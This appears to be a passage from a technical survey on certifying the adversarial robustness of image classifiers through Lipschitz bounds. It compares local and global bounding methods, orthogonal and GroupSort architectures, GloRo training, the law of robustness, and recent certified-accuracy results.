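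It is unclear how much of the bound's looseness in trained networks comes from using a global constant. In the two-input network with ten weight matrices, Scaman and Virmaux found a steepest slope of 10.0 at the training points and 17.1 anywhere on the grid. The steepest slope on the grid was only 1.7 times the steepest at a training point, while the product bound was over 1,100 times too large. Slopes around individual training points could still have been much smaller.

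### Slopes near the input

Like Wong and Kolter's bound, a local method first computes the range of each hidden unit's input in a ball around x, which determines which units can switch.

Fast-Lip, from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* by Weng, Zhang and colleagues, uses these ranges to bound the gradient. It works back through the layers, including the units that stay on, leaving out those that stay off, and allowing for both states of the others. This gives lower and upper bounds on each entry of the gradient.

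Avant and Morgansen's analytical bound reduces the loss from inactive units but not the loss from layers that stretch different directions. A unit that is active at the image still counts in full, because its input can rise. At x = 3 both units of the ramp are active, so the product of the local constants is still 2 and the radius is still 0.25.

The more precise global methods also have local versions. Latorre and colleagues narrow the range of each slope in LiPopt's polynomial, which gave smaller constants than the global version in tests on random networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) gives each unit its own slope range in the layer-by-layer method. Its proven upper bounds approach the norm of the exact gradient matrix as the input region shrinks.

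Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, 2023) added a test that can show when a local semidefinite bound is exact. The semidefinite programs are too large to solve for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so the researchers first build a smaller network that gives the same outputs near the chosen input.

### Following the score gap itself

On the ramp, even an exact local Lipschitz constant certifies a radius of only 2, while the true radius is 2.5, because the calculation uses the steepest slope for the whole path. Bound propagation avoids this loss by bounding the gap directly.

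Fast-Lin, from the same paper as Fast-Lip, does this with straight lines. Suppose a unit's input z can range from l < 0 to u > 0. Over that range,

uz/(u − l) ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Units that stay on or off throughout the ball need no approximation. Substituting these expressions layer by layer gives a lower bound on the gap that is linear in the original input, and the minimum of this bound over the ball is easy to compute.

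At x = 3, both units of the ramp stay on for R below 2, so the gap is exactly x − (x − 1) − 0.5 = 0.5. For R between 2 and 3, the second unit can switch off. Fast-Lin replaces that unit's output with the upper line, which gives a lower bound on the gap. The bound is smallest at x = 3 − R, where the line is zero and the bound equals 3 − R − 0.5 = 2.5 − R. The bound stays positive for every R below 2.5, so Fast-Lin certifies the exact distance.

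For ten stacked ramps, it certifies at least 2. The first copy's output is exactly 1 for all R below 2, and every later copy passes that value on unchanged. This requires keeping the expressions linear in x. If we recorded only a separate range for each unit, we would lose the information that the two units in a copy change together, and the range of their difference would widen at every layer.

| Method, ten stacked ramps at x = 3 | Certified radius |
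|---|---:|
| Product bound | 0.0005 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 0.016 |
| SeqLip, LipSDP or ECLipsE | 0.5 |
| Fast-Lin | at least 2 |
| True distance | 2.5 |

Current bound-propagation verifiers improve on Fast-Lin in two ways. They adjust the slopes of the lines to get the best bound on the gap in question, and when a unit could be either on or off, they bound the two cases separately. Doing this for every such unit would give the exact answer, but each unit would double the number of cases.

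Deep networks with ordinary training remain difficult for local methods too. As ranges widen from layer to layer, more units can switch, and each of these units adds some error to the bound. For example, Avant and Morgansen's local radius for CIFAR-10 barely covered one grey level.

### The methods compared on the same networks

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure the errors of other methods in two tests. In the first, they took the networks that distinguish 1s from 7s and computed the Lipschitz constant over inputs within a per-pixel distance of 0.1 of an image. In the second, they used networks with ten inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units, and computed the constant over the whole unit cube.

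The last column converts the errors into certified radii for an MNIST image whose margin is just large enough for the exact local constant to certify a per-pixel radius of 0.1. Each radius is that margin divided by the method's constant, assuming the method has its average error on that image.

| Method | Error, MNIST balls | Error, whole cube | Time, MNIST | Radius, MNIST |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
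| Exact (LipMIP) | 0% | 0% | 69 s | 0.100 |
| Linear relaxation of LipMIP | +39% | +362% | 0.2 s | 0.072 |
| Fast-Lip | +63% | +388% | 0.002 s | 0.061 |
| LipSDP | +114% | +39% | 21 s | 0.047 |
| Product bound | +213% | +997% | under 0.001 s | 0.032 |

Near an MNIST image, Fast-Lip certifies a radius almost twice that of the product bound and about 30% larger than that of LipSDP. Over the whole cube, where few units have a fixed state, its error is ten times that of LipSDP. Converting Euclidean constants to the per-pixel norm causes part of the error of LipSDP and the product bound on MNIST.

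The local methods could do slightly better than the last column shows, because they would give a smaller constant on a ball of radius below 0.1. The best radius is a trade-off between a small constant and a large ball.

The times are also not directly comparable, because LipSDP and the product bound need only one calculation per network, while Fast-Lip and LipMIP need one for each image. For 10,000 images of this kind, Fast-Lip would take about 20 seconds, roughly as long as one run of LipSDP, and LipMIP would take eight days.

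These networks have only 60 or 70 hidden units, so the comparison provides little evidence about the size of the gains in large ones. Jordan and Dimakis also found that the estimates became less accurate as training progressed.

### CLEVER: an estimate by sampling

Weng and colleagues' *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduces CLEVER, which estimates the local Lipschitz constant by sampling. CLEVER draws many batches of random points in the ball around x and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima and uses the distribution's upper endpoint as the estimate. Because the true constant may be larger, the estimate can't be used to prove robustness.

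In Jordan and Dimakis's tests, CLEVER's constant was on average 37% too low on the MNIST networks and 28% too high on the others. With a 37% underestimate, CLEVER would accept the whole ball of radius 0.1 around an image that has only 63% of the margin the exact constant requires.

More samples may not fix this. Suppose the inputs fill a 784-dimensional Euclidean ball, and the network is steep only in one cap whose flat face is a fifth of the way from the centre to the edge. The cap contains about a hundred-millionth of the ball's volume, so a million random samples would probably all miss it, but an attack that follows the gradient could still reach it.

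## Networks trained so that the bound is informative

Raghunathan and colleagues obtained useful certificates for networks with one hidden layer by training on the semidefinite bound. The product bound can also become useful, even in deep networks, if training keeps the layers' norms small while widening the margins. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. A network built from layers with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 with a margin of only 0.34.

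### Layers that stretch every direction equally

A product bound of 1 does not by itself guarantee large certified radii. Dividing each weight matrix of a plain ReLU network by its spectral norm and adjusting the biases gives a bound of 1, but this only rescales the scores and leaves every certified radius unchanged.

The radii grow only if the network can produce large margins under the limit, which is difficult when a weight matrix has one large singular value and many small ones. If a layer has singular values 1 and 0.1, it can shrink differences between images tenfold. After several such layers, the scores of different images may be almost equal while the product bound is still 1.

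An orthogonal matrix W avoids this. It satisfies WᵀW = I, so

‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖²

for every x. All its singular values are 1, so misalignment between layers costs nothing. If the activations preserve lengths as well, the gradient matrix of the hidden layers is orthogonal at every input. The product bound for these layers is then exact at any depth, and their local constant is the same everywhere. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs has to erase some directions, but Luo and colleagues show that its constant is still 1 if its rows are perpendicular and have length 1.

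### From a penalty to exact orthogonality

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix:

R(W) = (β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²,

where F marks the Frobenius norm and β sets the strength. As Brau and colleagues show, a gradient step of the right size on this penalty alone turns each singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. Starting from 0.5, four steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

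However, training trades the penalty off against the classification loss, so the matrices end up only close to orthogonal. If fifty layers each have norm 1.05, the product of the norms is 11.5. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, instead repeat this kind of step inside the network at every evaluation. They use two or three repetitions during training and 15 or more at the end.

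Another option is a formula that turns any unrestricted matrix into an orthogonal one. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

W = I − 2P, where P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

V can be any matrix with linearly independent columns. Multiplying out shows that P² = P, and P is symmetric, so

WᵀW = I − 4P + 4P² = I.

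Ordinary gradient descent can therefore adjust V freely while W stays orthogonal. For example, if V is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). It reverses the vector (1, 2) and leaves the perpendicular vector (2, −1) unchanged, so it is a reflection.

The formula produces only symmetric orthogonal matrices, so W cannot rotate the plane by 90 degrees, although two such matrices in a row can. If V is square, W is −I whatever V contains, which is why Lai and colleagues give V fewer columns than rows. For a convolution, they apply the same formula to the small matrix at each frequency of the Fourier transform. Some earlier methods approximate an orthogonal convolution with a truncated series or an iteration. Lai and colleagues warn that these methods can leave a layer with a constant above 1, which would make the certificate false.

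*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains the orthogonal matrix W directly. Each training step multiplies W by exp(A), which is orthogonal because Aᵀ = −A. The steps are small, so the first few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … are usually enough to compute exp(A). The small errors from cutting off the series would build up, so the method resets all singular values of W to 1 after each pass through the training data.

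LipNeXt also uses no ordinary convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

### The absolute value

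Orthogonal weights do not help with hidden units that are off. In 2018, Huster, Chiang and Chadha objected that ReLU networks with limited layer norms cannot represent even simple functions such as the absolute value. The usual ReLU network for it is

|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x).

The first matrix is the column (1, −1) and the output weights are (1, 1). Both have norm √2, so the product bound is 2, although |x| has Lipschitz constant 1. If the score gap is |x| − 1, the margin and the distance to the decision boundary are both 2 at x = 3, but the product bound certifies a radius of only 1. Composing k absolute values, each with its own shift, gives a function whose slope is still never steeper than 1, but the product bound grows to 2^k.

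Other weights do no better with one hidden layer. Suppose the first weights u_r and the output weights v_r satisfy ‖u‖‖v‖ ≤ 1. Only units with positive u_r affect the slope far to the right, and only units with negative u_r affect it far to the left. The sizes of the two slopes therefore add up to at most Σ|v_r u_r|, which is at most 1 by Cauchy–Schwarz. A symmetric V shape can thus have a slope of size at most 1/2 on each side, whatever the biases and number of units.

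Anil and colleagues proved a related result for networks of any depth. It covers networks whose matrices have norm at most 1 and whose activations act on each unit separately, never decrease and have slope at most 1. If such a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function. No layer can lengthen the gradient, so every layer has to preserve its length. A ReLU layer does this only if every unit that affects the output is on, in which case the layer acts linearly. In their experiments, the units of ReLU networks trained under this norm limit were on most of the time.

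Their solution, GroupSort, is an activation function that divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and replaces each pair (a, b) with its larger and smaller value. Locally, this either swaps the two values or leaves them in place, so it preserves the length of every gradient.

MaxMin represents the absolute value without loss. The first matrix maps x to (x, −x)/√2 and has norm 1. Sorting the pair gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2. The output weights (1, −1)/√2 also have norm 1 and turn this into

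(|x| + |x|)/2 = |x|.

The product bound is exactly 1 no matter how many folds we compose. Sorting can also reproduce the ReLU because, as *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) notes, sorting the pair (x, 0) puts relu(x) first.

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks whose weights have limited norms can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1. Brau and colleagues point out that the proof applies to the per-pixel norm and does not extend directly to the Euclidean norm.

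ReLUs can also represent the absolute value if we bound a whole residual block instead of its separate matrices. The block x − 2·relu(x) equals −|x|. Its slope is always 1 or −1, so its true constant is 1, but the usual rule for residual blocks gives 1 + 2 = 3. Several modern layers generalise this block. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that residual ReLU networks with constant 1 can approximate any single-output function with that constant on a bounded region. Huster and colleagues' objection therefore applies to the usual way of limiting ReLU networks, not to ReLUs themselves.

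### Training for wider margins

Once the architecture fixes the Lipschitz constant, the certified radius depends only on the margin. Tsuzuku and colleagues built this into the loss in Lipschitz-margin training. Their idea is to handicap the correct class by the largest amount that a perturbation of size ε could take from its margin. Lai and colleagues use a more general loss. With scores z and correct class t, it first computes

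p_t = exp((z_t − m)/T) / [exp((z_t − m)/T) + Σ_{j≠t} exp(z_j/T)],

where m is the handicap and T, the temperature, controls how sharply the loss responds to score differences. The loss is then

−T (1 − p_t)^β log p_t.

Setting T = 1, β = 0 and m = √2·L·ε gives Lipschitz-margin training. Suppose L and ε are both 1 and the scores are 3, 1 and 0, with the first class correct. With m = 0, p_t would be 0.84 and the loss 0.17. Subtracting m = √2 from the correct score lowers p_t to 0.57 and raises the loss to 0.57. The certified radius is 2/√2 = 1.41, which already exceeds ε, but widening the margin would still lower the loss.

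The factor (1 − p_t)^β reduces the loss on images whose margin is already wide. With β = 2, it multiplies the loss by 0.25 when p_t = 0.5 and by 0.01 when p_t = 0.9. Training then concentrates on images with narrow margins. On ImageNet, the share of images both classified correctly and certified at radius 36/255 rose from 35.3% to 36.6% when an otherwise unchanged network was trained with this loss. On CIFAR-10, the loss raised this share for the larger BRONet, the network of Lai and colleagues, at the same radius but lowered it from 43.0% to 42.5% at 108/255.

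Lai and colleagues motivate the loss with a theorem that networks with small Lipschitz constants cannot have wide margins everywhere. The intuition is sound, since the certified radii of two images from different classes cannot add up to more than the distance between the images. But their lower bound on the margin loss subtracts a complexity term, and the only limit they give for that term grows with the average length of an image, which is in the tens for CIFAR-10. When the Lipschitz constant and target margin are both about 1, the bound is negative and therefore trivial.

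### GloRo networks and the extra class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an output to the network that stands for "not certified". If the network predicts class c and L_j is the Lipschitz constant of the gap to class j, the new score is

f_⊥(x) = max over j ≠ c of (f_j(x) + L_j ε).

The extra output is the highest score that another class could reach, relative to class c, after a perturbation of size ε. If f_c(x) is higher than this output, every ratio g_j(x)/L_j exceeds ε and the prediction is certified. Training treats the extra output as one more class that is never correct. A steep transition anywhere in the network raises L_j for every image, so the loss penalizes steepness that the classification does not need.

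Their GloRo networks use MaxMin activations and compute L_j with the product bound. The table compares them with ordinary networks. The last column counts images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at the stated Euclidean radius.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 1.58 | ordinary | 99.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
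| MNIST, 1.58 | GloRo | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | ordinary | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | GloRo | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network has six convolutional and two dense layers, so it has as many weight matrices as AlexNet. Its product bound was 15.8, and a search found a slope of 11.0, so the bound was at most 44% too large. The ordinary network's product bound was in or near the tens of millions. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds with GloRo and 42 minutes with a method based on Wong and Kolter's bound.

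Leino and colleagues compute each weight matrix's spectral norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and approaches the norm from below. Stopping early therefore makes the Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the GloRo program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set at radius 1.58, although the model had many adversarial perturbations within that radius. Murray has since built a certifier that also covers rounding errors, by adding a separate bound on how much the computed scores can differ from the exact ones.

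### Whether a global constant must cost robustness

The argument against any single global constant depends on the score gap being flat within each class and steep between classes. Leino and colleagues prove that this shape can be avoided. If a local Lipschitz constant certifies a classifier at radius ε on some finite set of points, then another function makes the same predictions on those points, and its global constant certifies all of them at the same radius.

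The proof starts from the fact that certified points of different classes must be more than 2ε apart, because their balls of radius ε cannot overlap. The paper then builds a score from the distance to the boundaries between the points' regions. With two classes, a simpler function also works:

g(x) = ½ (distance to the nearest point of class B − distance to the nearest point of class A).

Each distance changes by at most as much as x moves, so g has Lipschitz constant 1. At a point of class A, the second distance is zero and the first is more than 2ε, so g is more than ε. The global constant therefore certifies radius ε there. The same argument holds for class B with the signs reversed.

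The theorem concerns a finite set, so it does not guarantee that the new function classifies other images well. It also does not show that training can find such a function. In the GloRo network for CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues found an average local slope of 3.7, a third of the steepest slope anywhere, so a local constant might still have certified larger radii.

### The law of robustness

A small Lipschitz constant can also require a very large network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered networks with p parameters trained on n inputs of d numbers each, scaled to length about 1. If the labels contain noise and the network fits them more closely than the noise level allows, they proved that, up to constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is at least

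√(nd/p).

The proof assumes that the data are spread out in many dimensions, so that a function with constant L typically varies by only about L/√d from one input to another. Because it varies so little, a function chosen in advance has only about an exp(−nd/L²) chance of fitting n independent noise terms. Networks with p parameters can represent only about e^p noticeably different functions, so for one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

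About n parameters are often enough to fit n labels, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd. The function g above also needs about nd parameters, because computing the distances requires storing n images of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 150 million, and for ImageNet at the usual resolution it is about 190 billion.

These figures are not exact thresholds, because the theorem doesn't specify its constants and images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. The bound also doesn't apply to networks that don't fit noisy labels. The law limits every architecture, including networks that use sorting, because it concerns the true Lipschitz constant rather than an estimate of it.

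A large network is necessary under these conditions but may not be enough. Hu and colleagues made LipNeXt four times as wide, which raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 on 400 ImageNet classes from 22.9% to 30.0%. But on CIFAR-10, doubling the width lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small dataset.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

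BRONet and LipNeXt are among the strongest recent networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. On CIFAR-10, their published results at three Euclidean radii are:

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| BRONet, synthetic images added | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
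| LipNeXt, synthetic images added | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The largest LipNeXt has about the same clean accuracy as an ordinary ResNet-56, though the best ordinary models exceed 99%. Much of the improvement comes from the synthetic images, which raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 8 points at the smallest radius and 12 at the largest. Brau and colleagues cite a finding by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

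Training can also trade accuracy at small radii for accuracy at large ones. One of Prach and Lampert's own networks, trained without synthetic images, has a certified accuracy of 49.0% at radius 108/255, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. Both networks in the table that were trained without synthetic images have lower certified accuracy at that radius.

The gap to ordinary models is much larger on ImageNet:

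| Network | Parameters | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BRONet, synthetic images added | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet images correctly, and the best models about 90%. The two LipNeXt rows describe separate networks, each trained for its own radius. The network trained for the larger radius has 16 points lower clean accuracy.

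Adding layers no longer makes the certificates collapse. When Hu and colleagues varied LipNeXt's depth at a fixed width, certified accuracy at radius 1 on the 400 classes was 22.4% with 8 blocks, 26.2% with 32 and 26.8% with 128. However, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Why per-pixel certificates lag behind

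The Euclidean radii above cover only very small changes when an attacker can alter every pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a radius of 108/255 covers a change of 1.9 grey levels to every value (108 divided by √3,072, or about 55). A radius of 36/255 covers two-thirds of a grey level, which is too small to include a one-level change to every value. By comparison, the best adversarially trained network that Brau and colleagues cite keeps 74% accuracy when attacks change each colour value by up to 8 grey levels, though this robustness is not proven.

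We could avoid the conversion by limiting each layer's Lipschitz constant in the per-pixel norm. In this norm, a matrix has a constant of at most 1 if the absolute weights in each row add up to at most 1. But this limit makes it hard for a network to react fully to several different pixels.

Suppose a classifier with d pixels has to separate a black image from every image with exactly one white pixel. The score max(x₁, …, x_d) − ½ does this with a constant of 1 and certifies a per-pixel radius of ½ at all these images. Now take a network with the row limit and activations that act on each unit separately, with slopes between −1 and 1. For any unit, let D_i be the change in its output when pixel i turns from black to white, and add up the sizes of D₁ to D_d:

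1. For an input pixel, the sum is 1, because only its own change counts.
2. A weighted sum whose absolute weights add up to at most 1 cannot raise this total above 1.
3. The activation cannot increase any of the changes.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 shows that the total is at most 1 for the final score as well, so some pixel changes the score by at most 1/d. The score must have opposite signs before and after that change, so its size is at most 1/(2d) at one of the two images. For MNIST, the certified radius at that image is at most 0.0006, far below one grey level, although a radius of ½ is possible.

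Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved impossibility results of this kind in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022). The results do not apply to sorting, because it can return the maximum, which responds fully to every pixel. They also do not apply to the distance units that Zhang, Cai and colleagues introduced in 2021, which compute ‖x − w‖∞ + b and have a per-pixel constant of 1 for any w. These units are hard to train because a maximum usually has a nonzero slope for only one input at a time, so each training image adjusts only one entry of w in each unit.

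Anil and colleagues trained GroupSort networks under the per-pixel limit, but their published condition for certifying a prediction is too weak. For a network with Lipschitz constant K, they require the margin to exceed Kε/2. It must exceed 2Kε, because two scores can each change by up to Kε in opposite directions.

Some of the best per-pixel certificates are converted from Euclidean ones, despite the loss in conversion. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) cites a state-of-the-art result that converts Euclidean guarantees from randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, so its guarantee holds only with high probability. The conversion loses more as images grow. On ImageNet, where an image has about 150,000 colour values, a Euclidean radius of 1 guarantees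 a per-pixel radius of only two-thirds of a grey level.
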